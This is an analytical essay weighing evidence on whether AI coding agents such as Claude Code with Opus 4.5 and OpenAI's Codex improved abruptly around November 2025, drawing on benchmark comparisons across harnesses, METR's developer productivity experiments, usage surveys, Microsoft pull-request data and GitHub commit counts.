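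OpenAI promoted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long tasks, saying it could work independently for hours and had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. At medium effort, the model also did better than GPT-5.1-Codex while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. METR, however, found that its improvement over GPT-5 was only in line with the existing trend.

### Compaction and the harnesses

OpenAI attributed the long runs to compaction. When a session nears the limit of the context window, Codex cuts the history down to what seems most important and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. Without compaction, a large reorganization of a program could fail because the conversation no longer fit in the window.

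Compaction predated Codex-Max. Willison pointed out on the day of the release that Claude Code already summarized earlier turns automatically when it ran out of room, and wondered whether Codex-Max was just better at it. The training was new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls Codex-Max the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows. Compaction is therefore partly a feature of the model and partly of the harness, and OpenAI had it switched on for all the test scores it published with the release.

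Compaction probably helped with some jobs much more than others. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a related method, which keeps the full record but shortens old results in the model's context when space runs low. The method produced large gains when the context window was tight and made little difference when there was plenty of room. So compaction could have greatly helped a four-hour translation of a code library without affecting a ten-minute bug fix.

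The harnesses were also changing constantly. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that five open-source harnesses, including Codex, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. OpenAI was still improving compaction after the holidays, and its *Codex changelog* for January 2026 lists a fix to how Codex estimated tokens during compaction. A programmer who opened Codex in October and again in January was using noticeably different software, regardless of which model it ran.

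*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the critique of METR's chart, argues that much of the improvement in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, and that the chart doesn't show this because METR tests models in its own harness.

### Testing models and harnesses separately

To separate these causes, researchers would have to run Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in both the October and December versions of Claude Code, testing each combination several times on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this kind of design for medical tasks. It runs every model in every harness repeatedly and divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, how well the two suit each other, and chance.

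The nearest equivalent for November compares Claude Code with an unrelated harness. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to install the software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team that runs the benchmark had tested models in its own harness, CORE-Agent, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent in results from Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives both sets of scores.

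| Model | Released in 2025 | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, but no higher in CORE-Agent. Switching the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 18 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for Opus 4.5, but lowered the score of Opus 4.1. Since the effect of the model depended on the harness, and vice versa, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the improvement each one caused.

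The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back a stronger one.

Most of the programmers in question were not switching from CORE-Agent. For someone who already used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, moving to Opus 4.5 raised the score from 62% to 78%, or about 40% fewer failures. This is the best direct evidence that the model mattered, but it is weak, because *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists only one run for each of these combinations and the two models differ by seven tasks out of 45. The team later corrected grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%, but it describes rechecking only that model's answers, so the corrected score isn't comparable with the others.

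METR (2026) found no such advantage for Claude Code over ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 on many random resamples of the results to allow for chance. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, so neither harness was clearly better. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of the resamples. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

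This is a serious problem for the claim that the harnesses caused most of the change. METR had tested Claude Code and Codex, and Opus 4.5's long time horizon does not depend on Claude Code. But the limitation METR suspected in its Codex-Max test applies here too, since both products are built for use with a programmer and METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

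METR also changed its testing software in January 2026, which made little difference overall. On the new set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 56 and 57 minutes. But METR found that o3 and another older model, GPT-4o, scored significantly better with the old software on the original tasks. The larger shifts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, described earlier, could be due to chance.

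Later studies of other models mostly find that the harness has a modest effect on success and a large one on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness changed a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed about fortyfold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%.

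There are exceptions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which a single model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses, and another in which five harnesses made a difference of only 4.9 points. It concludes that a harness that helps one model may hurt another, which fits the result for Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench.

### When only the harness changes

Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping one model fixed while testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from the makers of the Qwen models, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The later releases showed no statistically significant increase in bugs fixed, though they used nearly twice as many tokens. Months of work on a harness evidently do not guarantee a better agent. However, Qwen Code is a different product from Claude Code, and with 50 tasks the researchers could easily have missed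 a small gain.

Changes to a harness can certainly make an agent worse. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium to reduce delays.
- On March 26, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, Claude Code went on clearing it at every turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things.
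- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. One of Anthropic's tests later showed a 3% drop in performance from an instruction of this kind.

Willison (2026) commented that "the models themselves were not to blame". Many users had assumed that the model had become worse, and Anthropic's own tests had not reproduced the problems at first. Programmers could make the same mistake about an improvement. If an update to Claude Code had made agents better in late November, they would probably have credited Opus 4.5, and benchmarks might not have revealed the error.

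### A cheaper Opus

Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, down from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also removed the Opus-specific limits for Claude Code subscribers with access to the model. It raised the overall limits of its Max and Team Premium plans so that those subscribers could use Opus, its strongest model, about as much as they had previously used Sonnet. The looser limits may have mattered more to them than the price per token, because they paid a fixed monthly fee.

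Sonnet 4.5 still had a lower list price, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but Opus 4.5 needed fewer tokens. If Opus used 48% fewer output tokens, work that took $15 of output from Sonnet would take $13 from Opus. Each time an agent resends the conversation, it also incurs input charges, so the whole job could still cost more with Opus.

According to *Claude Code*, the CORE-Bench leaderboard's page on that harness, running the full set of tasks cost $332 with Opus 4.1, $68 with Sonnet 4.5 and $87 with Opus 4.5. The cost per solved task was about $17.50 for Opus 4.1 and about $2.50 for each of the 4.5 models. These figures don't include discounts for repeated input, but they suggest that programmers could use Opus 4.5, the better model, for roughly the same money per finished job as Sonnet 4.5.

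Price cannot be the whole explanation. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than Sonnet 4.5, so making the old Opus cheaper would not have helped. Anthropic's price cut also doesn't explain why Codex improved, and it had little to do with Willison's first impression, since he had tried Opus 4.5 as a preview.

### Two weeks off, with higher limits

Fowler and Willison both think the Christmas break helped by giving programmers time to try the new models. Willison recalled that by January he and many others were ready to use them for real work.

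The companies encouraged this. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* doubled usage limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from December 25 to 31. OpenAI doubled Codex's limits until January 1, according to Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday*. In February, OpenAI doubled them again for paying users for two months, according to CIOL, a technology news site.

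Anthropic's offer excluded its Team and Enterprise plans, so it mainly helped people working on their own projects. A new personal project is an easy test for an agent because there is no existing code to fit in with, there are no colleagues to object to the style, and a bug may do no harm. The holidays could therefore have given more people a chance to try agents and also made agents seem more reliable than they would be at work.

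But time off alone can't have caused the change. Programmers had a Christmas break in 2024 too, before Claude Code existed, and some noticed the improvement before the 2025 holidays. The writer Paul Ford, whom Willison quotes, dates it to November. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dates it to December, which fits the holiday explanation but also the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11.

### Practice and word of mouth

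Some of the improvement may have come from programmers getting better at using agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but between late September and early January the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, went from less than 25 minutes to more than 45. They lengthened smoothly, with no jump when Opus 4.5 came out.

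Anthropic argues that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed, because better models alone should have produced sudden jumps in turn length. This is reasonable, but turn length is a poor measure of model quality because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because people returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work, or because the number of users was growing fast.

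The study has clearer evidence that habits change with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. A programmer can save a lot of time this way without any change in the model.

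Knowing the subject helps too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to be intermediate or above. A language model judged both success and expertise, which here means knowledge of the task rather than practice with agents. Still, the result fits Willison's remark that the agent builds the right thing if he describes it well enough.

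Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, partly because people used Claude Code more for writing and data analysis, which grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%. Without those sessions, the share still fell from about 37% to 24%. Agents may have been leaving fewer bugs, but the period also includes newer models, such as Opus 4.6.

Imitation is harder to measure, but there are examples. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theaters, had found AI coding tools useless for two years. In January 2026 he described trying Claude Code again because he had heard that AI was changing programming, and being astonished by it.

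People like Ashworth could make steady progress look like a sudden jump. On METR's original estimates, someone who had tried Claude Code at its launch in February 2025 and returned in December would have gone from a model with a time horizon of 56 minutes to one with a time horizon of 289 minutes, a fivefold increase. That is about twice as large as the increase from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. If many people returned in the same few weeks after hearing the same reports, they would naturally credit the latest model with progress that had taken most of a year.

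### Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5

Willison's first trial avoided that problem because he switched directly from the new model to the old one. He used a preview of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code over the weekend before its release, working on sqlite-utils, his tool for handling databases. In two days the model did most of the work on 20 commits, which changed 39 files, added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173. His access expired at 8 p.m. on Sunday with a few issues left to fix, so he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and, he wrote the next day, "kept on working at the same pace".

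This was a small natural experiment, because the programmer, project and harness stayed the same. If Opus 4.5 had transformed his work, he should have noticed when he lost access to it. Yet a year later he remembered it as the first model he had used in Claude Code that was right by default.

The trial was too small to rule out a real difference. If five issues remained, each of which would take a person half an hour, then on METR's curves Sonnet 4.5 would fail on an average of 1.25 of them and Opus 4.5 on 1.05. If both curves had the same slope, the difference would still be only half a failure. Opus 4.5 had also had two days to do the large reorganizations, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been left with the easier jobs. Willison concluded that ordinary work was a less effective test of a new model than he had expected.

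He may also have been limited by how fast he could check the code. If he was still checking everything closely, as programmers had learned to do with earlier agents, a somewhat more accurate model would hardly have made him faster. Programmers save a lot of time only when they check less, and it takes more than a weekend to find out whether that is safe. Both of his judgments could then be right, since the model could have been better from the start even if he needed the following weeks of practice to benefit from it. Alternatively, he may have simplified his later account in hindsight.

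In the same launch-day post, Willison suggested a better test. He asked AI companies to publish prompts that had failed with the previous model and succeeded with the new one, and admitted that he had let his own collection of such tasks run out.

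## Whether programmers got more done

Willison's weekend with Opus 4.5 was one of the few direct comparisons from November itself. Most of the programmers who agreed with him wrote weeks or months later, and some had newer models by then. Experiments and records of programmers' output are a better guide to how much work agents saved. They suggest that programmers were saving time by early 2026, but none shows a clear break in November 2025.

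### Programmers who noticed a change

Willison has collected four of the accounts below on his blog, and Fowler quotes the fifth, by Adam Tornhill.

| Programmer | Account from | When the change came | Model or tool | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Ashworth, maker of theater software | January 2026 | "a few weeks ago" | Claude Code with Opus | Built a lighting design application in a few days |
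| Paul Ford, writer and former head of a software firm | February 2026 | November 2025 | Claude Code | Finished side projects that had waited ten years or more |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | February 2026 | December 2025 | None named | No project described |
| Max Woolf, programmer | February 2026 | With Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 | Began rewriting scikit-learn, a large machine learning library, in the language Rust |
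| Adam Tornhill, programmer for almost four decades | Quoted in May 2026 | "late 2025" | None named | Stopped writing code by hand |

Only Ford names November, though Woolf credits a model that came out that month. Karpathy made the strongest claim, writing that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for "a number of asterisks". Willison thought better of the earlier agents, saying on the podcast that their code mostly worked. Tornhill gives only a vague date because he did not realize at the time that he had written his last lines of code.

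Woolf published his account in the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. He had been trying to make the latest models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept succeeding. He compares the models before Opus 4.5 with all those since, so his account covers more than the November change. Willison's collection also includes a note by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, but it concerns an open problem that a later model, Opus 4.6, had solved, not a programming job.

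Woolf and Ashworth were skeptics, so they were less likely than enthusiasts to see an improvement because they expected one. But a skeptic who tried Claude Code again that winter and still found it useless had little reason to post about it, and Willison had little reason to quote them.

Several accounts are about work that would not otherwise have happened. Ashworth's application has an audience of three people, and he said he could never have justified the time to write it by hand. Ford, who used to price software for a living, reckoned he would have paid $25,000 to have his personal website rebuilt and charged $350,000 for a data conversion he did for a friend. The $350,000 would have covered a team of four for four to six months, plus maintenance. Ford did this kind of work for fun, in the evenings and at weekends, on a $200-a-month plan. These are real benefits, but they don't show how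 much faster he would finish work he had to do anyway.

### Two projects with a public record

Two of the projects on Willison's blog are easier to check because the code is public. In the first, from December 2025, he had GPT-5.2 translate JustHTML, a library that reads HTML, the code of web pages, from Python to JavaScript. Emil Stenström had built the original library with coding agents. The translation took 4.5 hours, and Willison put in as little effort as he could. The agent had the library's tests and a finished program to copy, which is more guidance than most programming jobs come with. Willison did it "purely out of curiosity", so this too was extra work rather than a faster way of doing something he had planned.

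The second is a more conventional piece of engineering. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, proposed a large set of changes to Liquid, a tool he created in 2005 to fill web page templates with data. He had started two days earlier by giving an agent a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's 974 unit tests and measured its speed. The agent generated possible improvements and tested them one at a time. After about 120 experiments, the proposal contained 93 commits. With these changes, Liquid ran 53% faster on the benchmark and made 61% fewer memory allocations.

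The individual changes were small. One introduced a faster way to find the next piece of a template, which cut the time to read a template by about 12%. Another stored the text versions of the numbers from 0 to 999 so that Liquid would not have to recreate them, which saved 267 allocations per page. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over 20 years without making these changes, so the agent evidently did useful work that they had not got around to. But "make it faster" is an ideal goal for an agent, because a script can check after every attempt whether the code got faster. By March, Lütke also had access to newer models than those available in November.

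Willison points out that Lütke's activity on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, rose sharply after November. Lütke made 1,658 contributions in a year, with few between June and November and many more from December to February. The timing fits the November claim well, but this is one person's record, and a chief executive who starts programming again is an unusual case.

### The case against

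Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said at a conference in 2026 that "coding is solved". Studdert (2026), in *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*, reports that Cherny had written no code by hand that year and was shipping dozens of pull requests a day from his phone. Many people who object to statements like this accept that agents write code quickly but dispute that this means getting much more done.

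The simplest objection is that programmers spend most of their time on work other than writing code. Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work of making software, and the rest includes working out what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding takes a share *f* of the work and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) times as fast. Doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job only 14% to 21% faster, close to Dubach's estimate of 15% to 25%. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would be 33% to 54% faster.

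This assumes that agents do nothing for the other 65% to 75% of the work, which is too pessimistic, since they can also trace bugs, write tests and explain unfamiliar code. The share of time spent coding also varies a lot between programmers. For someone who spends 80% of the time coding, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 67% faster, and cutting coding time to zero would make it five times as fast. An independent developer like Willison is probably nearer to this than an engineer at a large company who spends half the week in meetings, so the two could use the same agent equally well and reach very different conclusions about it.

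A second objection is that somebody has to read the code. According to a post on threedots.tech, a site about software development, reviewing 50,000 lines written by an AI is much harder than reviewing 50,000 lines written by a person, and a team that can't risk an outage has to do it. The review can then take up any time saved by writing the code faster.

The AI education group fast.ai published the essay *Build to Last* on October 30, 2025, less than four weeks before Opus 4.5 came out. The essay describes developers who abandon the practices that lead to understanding and to lasting software, and junior engineers who solve problems without understanding the solutions. This objection still applies to better models, and a more dependable agent could make the problem worse, because its users have fewer occasions to find out how their code works. If the essay is right, the harm will come years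 later, when someone has to change a program that nobody understands, and it won't show up in studies that last a few months.

*Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity as the value of the software divided by the money spent on it. By this definition, a team that finishes twice as many features is no more productive if customers don't want the extra ones. Shore also thinks that even speed can't be measured objectively, because features, bug fixes and pull requests vary in size. So neither rising nor flat counts of code can show whether Willison is right.

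### METR's two experiments

The dissenters' best-known evidence is an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers normally make that choice themselves, and if they use AI mostly for easy tasks, it will seem more helpful than it is.

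The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, using the latest tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were unreliable.

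| Developers | Experiment | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Other writers have misreported these results in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the 18% as a finding that AI now boosts productivity. Both of the later intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, errs the other way by calling the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, when it went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a swing that large only about 2% of the time. But only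 ten of the 16 developers returned, and they may not have been typical, which could explain some of the swing.

### Why the second experiment probably understates the gain

The experiment required developers to do some of their work without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer wanted to. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

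Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take an hour each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI or 20 without. AI reduces the total from 29 hours to 11, a saving of 62%. If the programmer submits only the nine ordinary tasks to an experiment, the experiment will show no saving. Even with all ten, it might show a saving of only 21%, if it uses the geometric mean of the proportional changes, which gives the long task no extra weight.

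There were other problems too:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.
- Some developers didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time without AI is too low.
- Some worked on something else while the agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.
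- Some reported that the quality of the code, or the amount of tests and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI, so the finished work was not always comparable.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. However, the developers held back tasks on which they *expected* AI to help a lot, and developers in the first experiment had been badly wrong about how much it helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to check whether such expectations predicted the time saved. Across all the developers, AI saved 6% of the time, with 12% saved on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, but the saving was modest even on the tasks where they expected the most help.

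TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data, using assumptions chosen to favor AI. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%. If half of all developers and tasks were missing, and these resembled the most favorable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. But this kind of adjustment can't account for tasks unlike any that were submitted, such as one that AI would cut from 20 hours to two. The true saving could therefore be higher, but the experiment can't determine by how much.

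METR's study also can't isolate the effect of the November models. It began about three months before Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, and its results combine tasks from the whole period, so a speedup could have come from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 as easily as from the November models. Splitting the data at November 24 would not solve this, because METR saw developers become more reluctant to work without AI as agents spread. As agents improved, the study would have missed more of the tasks where they helped most.

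METR's researchers concluded from their conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. They called their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### A redesigned experiment

METR has since tried a study design in which no one has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published on November 30, every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training a language model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

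Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the result covers only that one task, and a program's running time is easy to measure and improve by trial and error, as with Liquid. The study also compares two models, both released after November 2025, rather than AI with no AI. Still, the same design would have tested the November claim well. If METR had given half of a group Sonnet 4.5 and the other half Opus 4.5, it would have measured how much the new model sped people up without relying on their memories.

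### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers in METR's first experiment misjudged how fast they were working, which is a reason to be careful with everyone's impressions, including Willison's. Even programmers with long experience can make this mistake. A programmer who waits for an agent, reads its code and corrects it may remember the effort saved better than the time spent.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important. METR's example is a researcher who has an agent build an interactive dashboard that might have taken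 days to build by hand but wasn't essential to the research.

In METR's first experiment, developers thought AI had reduced their time to about 80% of what it would have been, when it had actually increased it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, a threefold speedup would really be twofold, which is still much more than either of METR's experiments found. But the error may not be the same size now, and it may be larger among people who like the tools most.

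Several signs suggest that the survey overstates the gains. METR examined the claims of seven people who said their work had become at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

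Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. They felt a large change over a period that includes November, but two estimates a year apart can't show whether it was sudden or gradual, and respondents made the March 2025 estimate from memory.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven members of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared this with the time each person had spent. By this measure, Claude Code made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The staff's own estimates were lower than the language model's, the reverse of the first experiment's result.

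METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day. People also give agents the jobs that agents do well, and do extra jobs of little value. Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. The person with the highest figure had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time. Part of the 13-fold speedup may therefore come from running agents in parallel, which METR's experiments could not capture because they involved one task at a time. The analysis has no figures for October 2025, so the January speedups can't be attributed to the November models.

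### More code, from more agents

If many programmers became much more productive that winter, some of the gain should show up in how much code they produced. The most careful study of this comes from Microsoft, where the use of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, spread widely from early January 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents.

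They compared active engineers who had used either agent in the week of January 5 with colleagues who never used one. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier records of how the two groups' output rose and fell together, then used it to predict the adopters' output after January 5 from that of the other group. Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

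The adopters chose to use the agents, so their output may have been about to rise anyway. To check this, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date of October 6, 2025, and found no clear difference (1.1% fewer pull requests, with an interval that easily included zero). The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. In contrast, an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, found a gain that was gone by the third month. Better agents may explain the difference, although the two studies also measured output differently.

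Engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in their own weeks without any use, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. This is weaker evidence, because engineers have more reason to open a coding agent in weeks when they have a lot of coding to do. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

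A gain of about a quarter is substantial for a company with tens of thousands of engineers, but it is much smaller than Karpathy's contrast between "didn't work" and "work" would suggest, or than the threefold speedup in METR's survey. Some of the difference arises because the study averages over engineers who have other duties and who already had Copilot in their code editors. The 24% measures what happened when people who had older AI tools started using command-line agents, which by then ran on models at least as good as Opus 4.5. It does not measure the effect of the November models.

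Anthropic has reported a far larger increase. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers at Anthropic were more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that agents don't use more lines for the same job. Other researchers at METR disagree with the conclusion. The baseline ends in 2024, so the increase also includes any gains made in 2025 before Opus 4.5.

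### Looking for November in the commit counts

According to *Octoverse*, GitHub's annual report, commits rose 25% in 2025, to nearly 1 billion, and merged pull requests rose 23%. The busiest month in the report was August, with almost 100 million commits, or about 23 million a week. In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said the number had reached 275 million a week, a figure Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. If GitHub counted commits the same way both times, the weekly number grew about twelvefold in eight months.

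This is the most dramatic change in any of the data, and most of it must have happened between late summer 2025 and the following spring. But an agent can make any number of commits, so the count may not reflect how much work got done. Daigle also reported that use of GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other automated jobs, rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in the week he was writing. The amount of code that people tested there evidently grew much more slowly than the number of commits. Without monthly figures, we can't tell whether the rise in commits started in November, in January or with Opus 4.6 in February.

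*The Return That Wasn't* (2026) looked directly for a break in November by comparing the public commits of a sample of 1,762 GitHub users from August to October 2025 with those from November to January. Only about 6% of users had a meaningful increase, defined as commits at least doubling and rising by ten or more. It then tried other months as the start of the change. July gave 13.9%, August 12.8% and November 2.2%, so it concluded that November was the weakest candidate.

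That conclusion is too strong. It is also not quite accurate, because December was lower still, at 1.7%. Most of the people in the sample had been active at some time between May and October. People found during a busy period tend to look less busy later, whatever happens to AI, so later months will almost automatically show fewer increases. The median user in the main sample went from 35 commits to 1.5. Programmers in general did not stop working that winter, so the sampling must account for much of the drop.

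A smaller group of 162 users, chosen for their activity in March and April, should be less affected by this problem. Among them, 6.2% had a meaningful increase and 32.1% a meaningful decrease. That counts against a sudden surge among established public contributors. But the data leave out people new to GitHub and private code, where most professional work happens. The data also include the Christmas holidays, and ten accounts made 83.8% of all the commits.

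Part of the growth came from agents. By late September 2026, 32.5% of the public pull requests sampled for Amplifying's *Agent Trends* were marked as made by an agent. AI World, which tracks contributions to critical open-source projects, found that human-authored work there had also grown, from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, before falling for two months in a row from March 2026. The fall does not necessarily mean that people were doing less, because as more programmers let agents submit work under the agents' own names, less of it is counted as human-authored.

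### Bugs and failed releases

Extra code is useful only if it works and reaches users. Bowley accepts that AI speeds up coding but cites a report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests and releases for software teams. CircleCI found that less code was reaching production, the version customers use, and that instability was increasing. Bowley thinks that teams with good tests and frequent releases are benefiting from AI, but that they are a small minority and that faster coding is probably making things worse for most others.

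The largest dataset on this comes from Faros AI, which collects records from companies' development tools. By May 2026 it covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding*'s summary of the results, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

Developers who ship more code can be expected to produce more bugs. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying, because extra code alone wouldn't explain it. The agents' code may have been worse, people may have checked it less carefully, or each pull request may have become larger. Faros had already recorded a steep rise in review time in 2025, so at least that part of the problem began before the November models.

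## What changed in the work of software engineers

Willison returned to Lenny's Podcast in November 2026, and its host, Lenny Rachitsky, introduced the episode in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (2026). Willison, a professional software engineer for 27 years, said that the job had changed more in the past year than in the rest of his career combined. The measured gains in output are much more modest, but a job can change a lot even if people don't get much more done. Programmers who used to type code may now spend the day describing it, testing it and deciding how much of it to read.

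### Three ways of working

Programmers who use agents work in three main ways, which differ in who writes the code, who reads it and who answers for it.

| Way of working | Who writes the code | Who reads it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | An AI | Nobody | The person who asked for it, ideally the only one a bug can hurt |
| Agentic engineering | Mostly agents | A professional engineer | The same engineer |
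| Dark factory | Agents | Nobody | The company that ships it |

Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in 2025 for building software without looking at the code, which he recommended for fun and for prototypes. Many people now use the term for any programming with AI, but Willison keeps to the narrow meaning. He approves of vibe coding as long as a bug can hurt only the person who made the program. That can be hard to judge. Someone who doesn't program may not know, for example, that a tool that collects data from other people's websites can overload those sites with requests.

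Willison first called agentic engineering "vibe engineering". He proposed the name, partly as a joke, in *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025) in October 2025, a month before Opus 4.5 came out. He used it to describe how experienced professionals speed up their work with language models while staying "proudly and confidently accountable" for the software. He switched to "agentic engineering" in February 2026 because other people were using that term.

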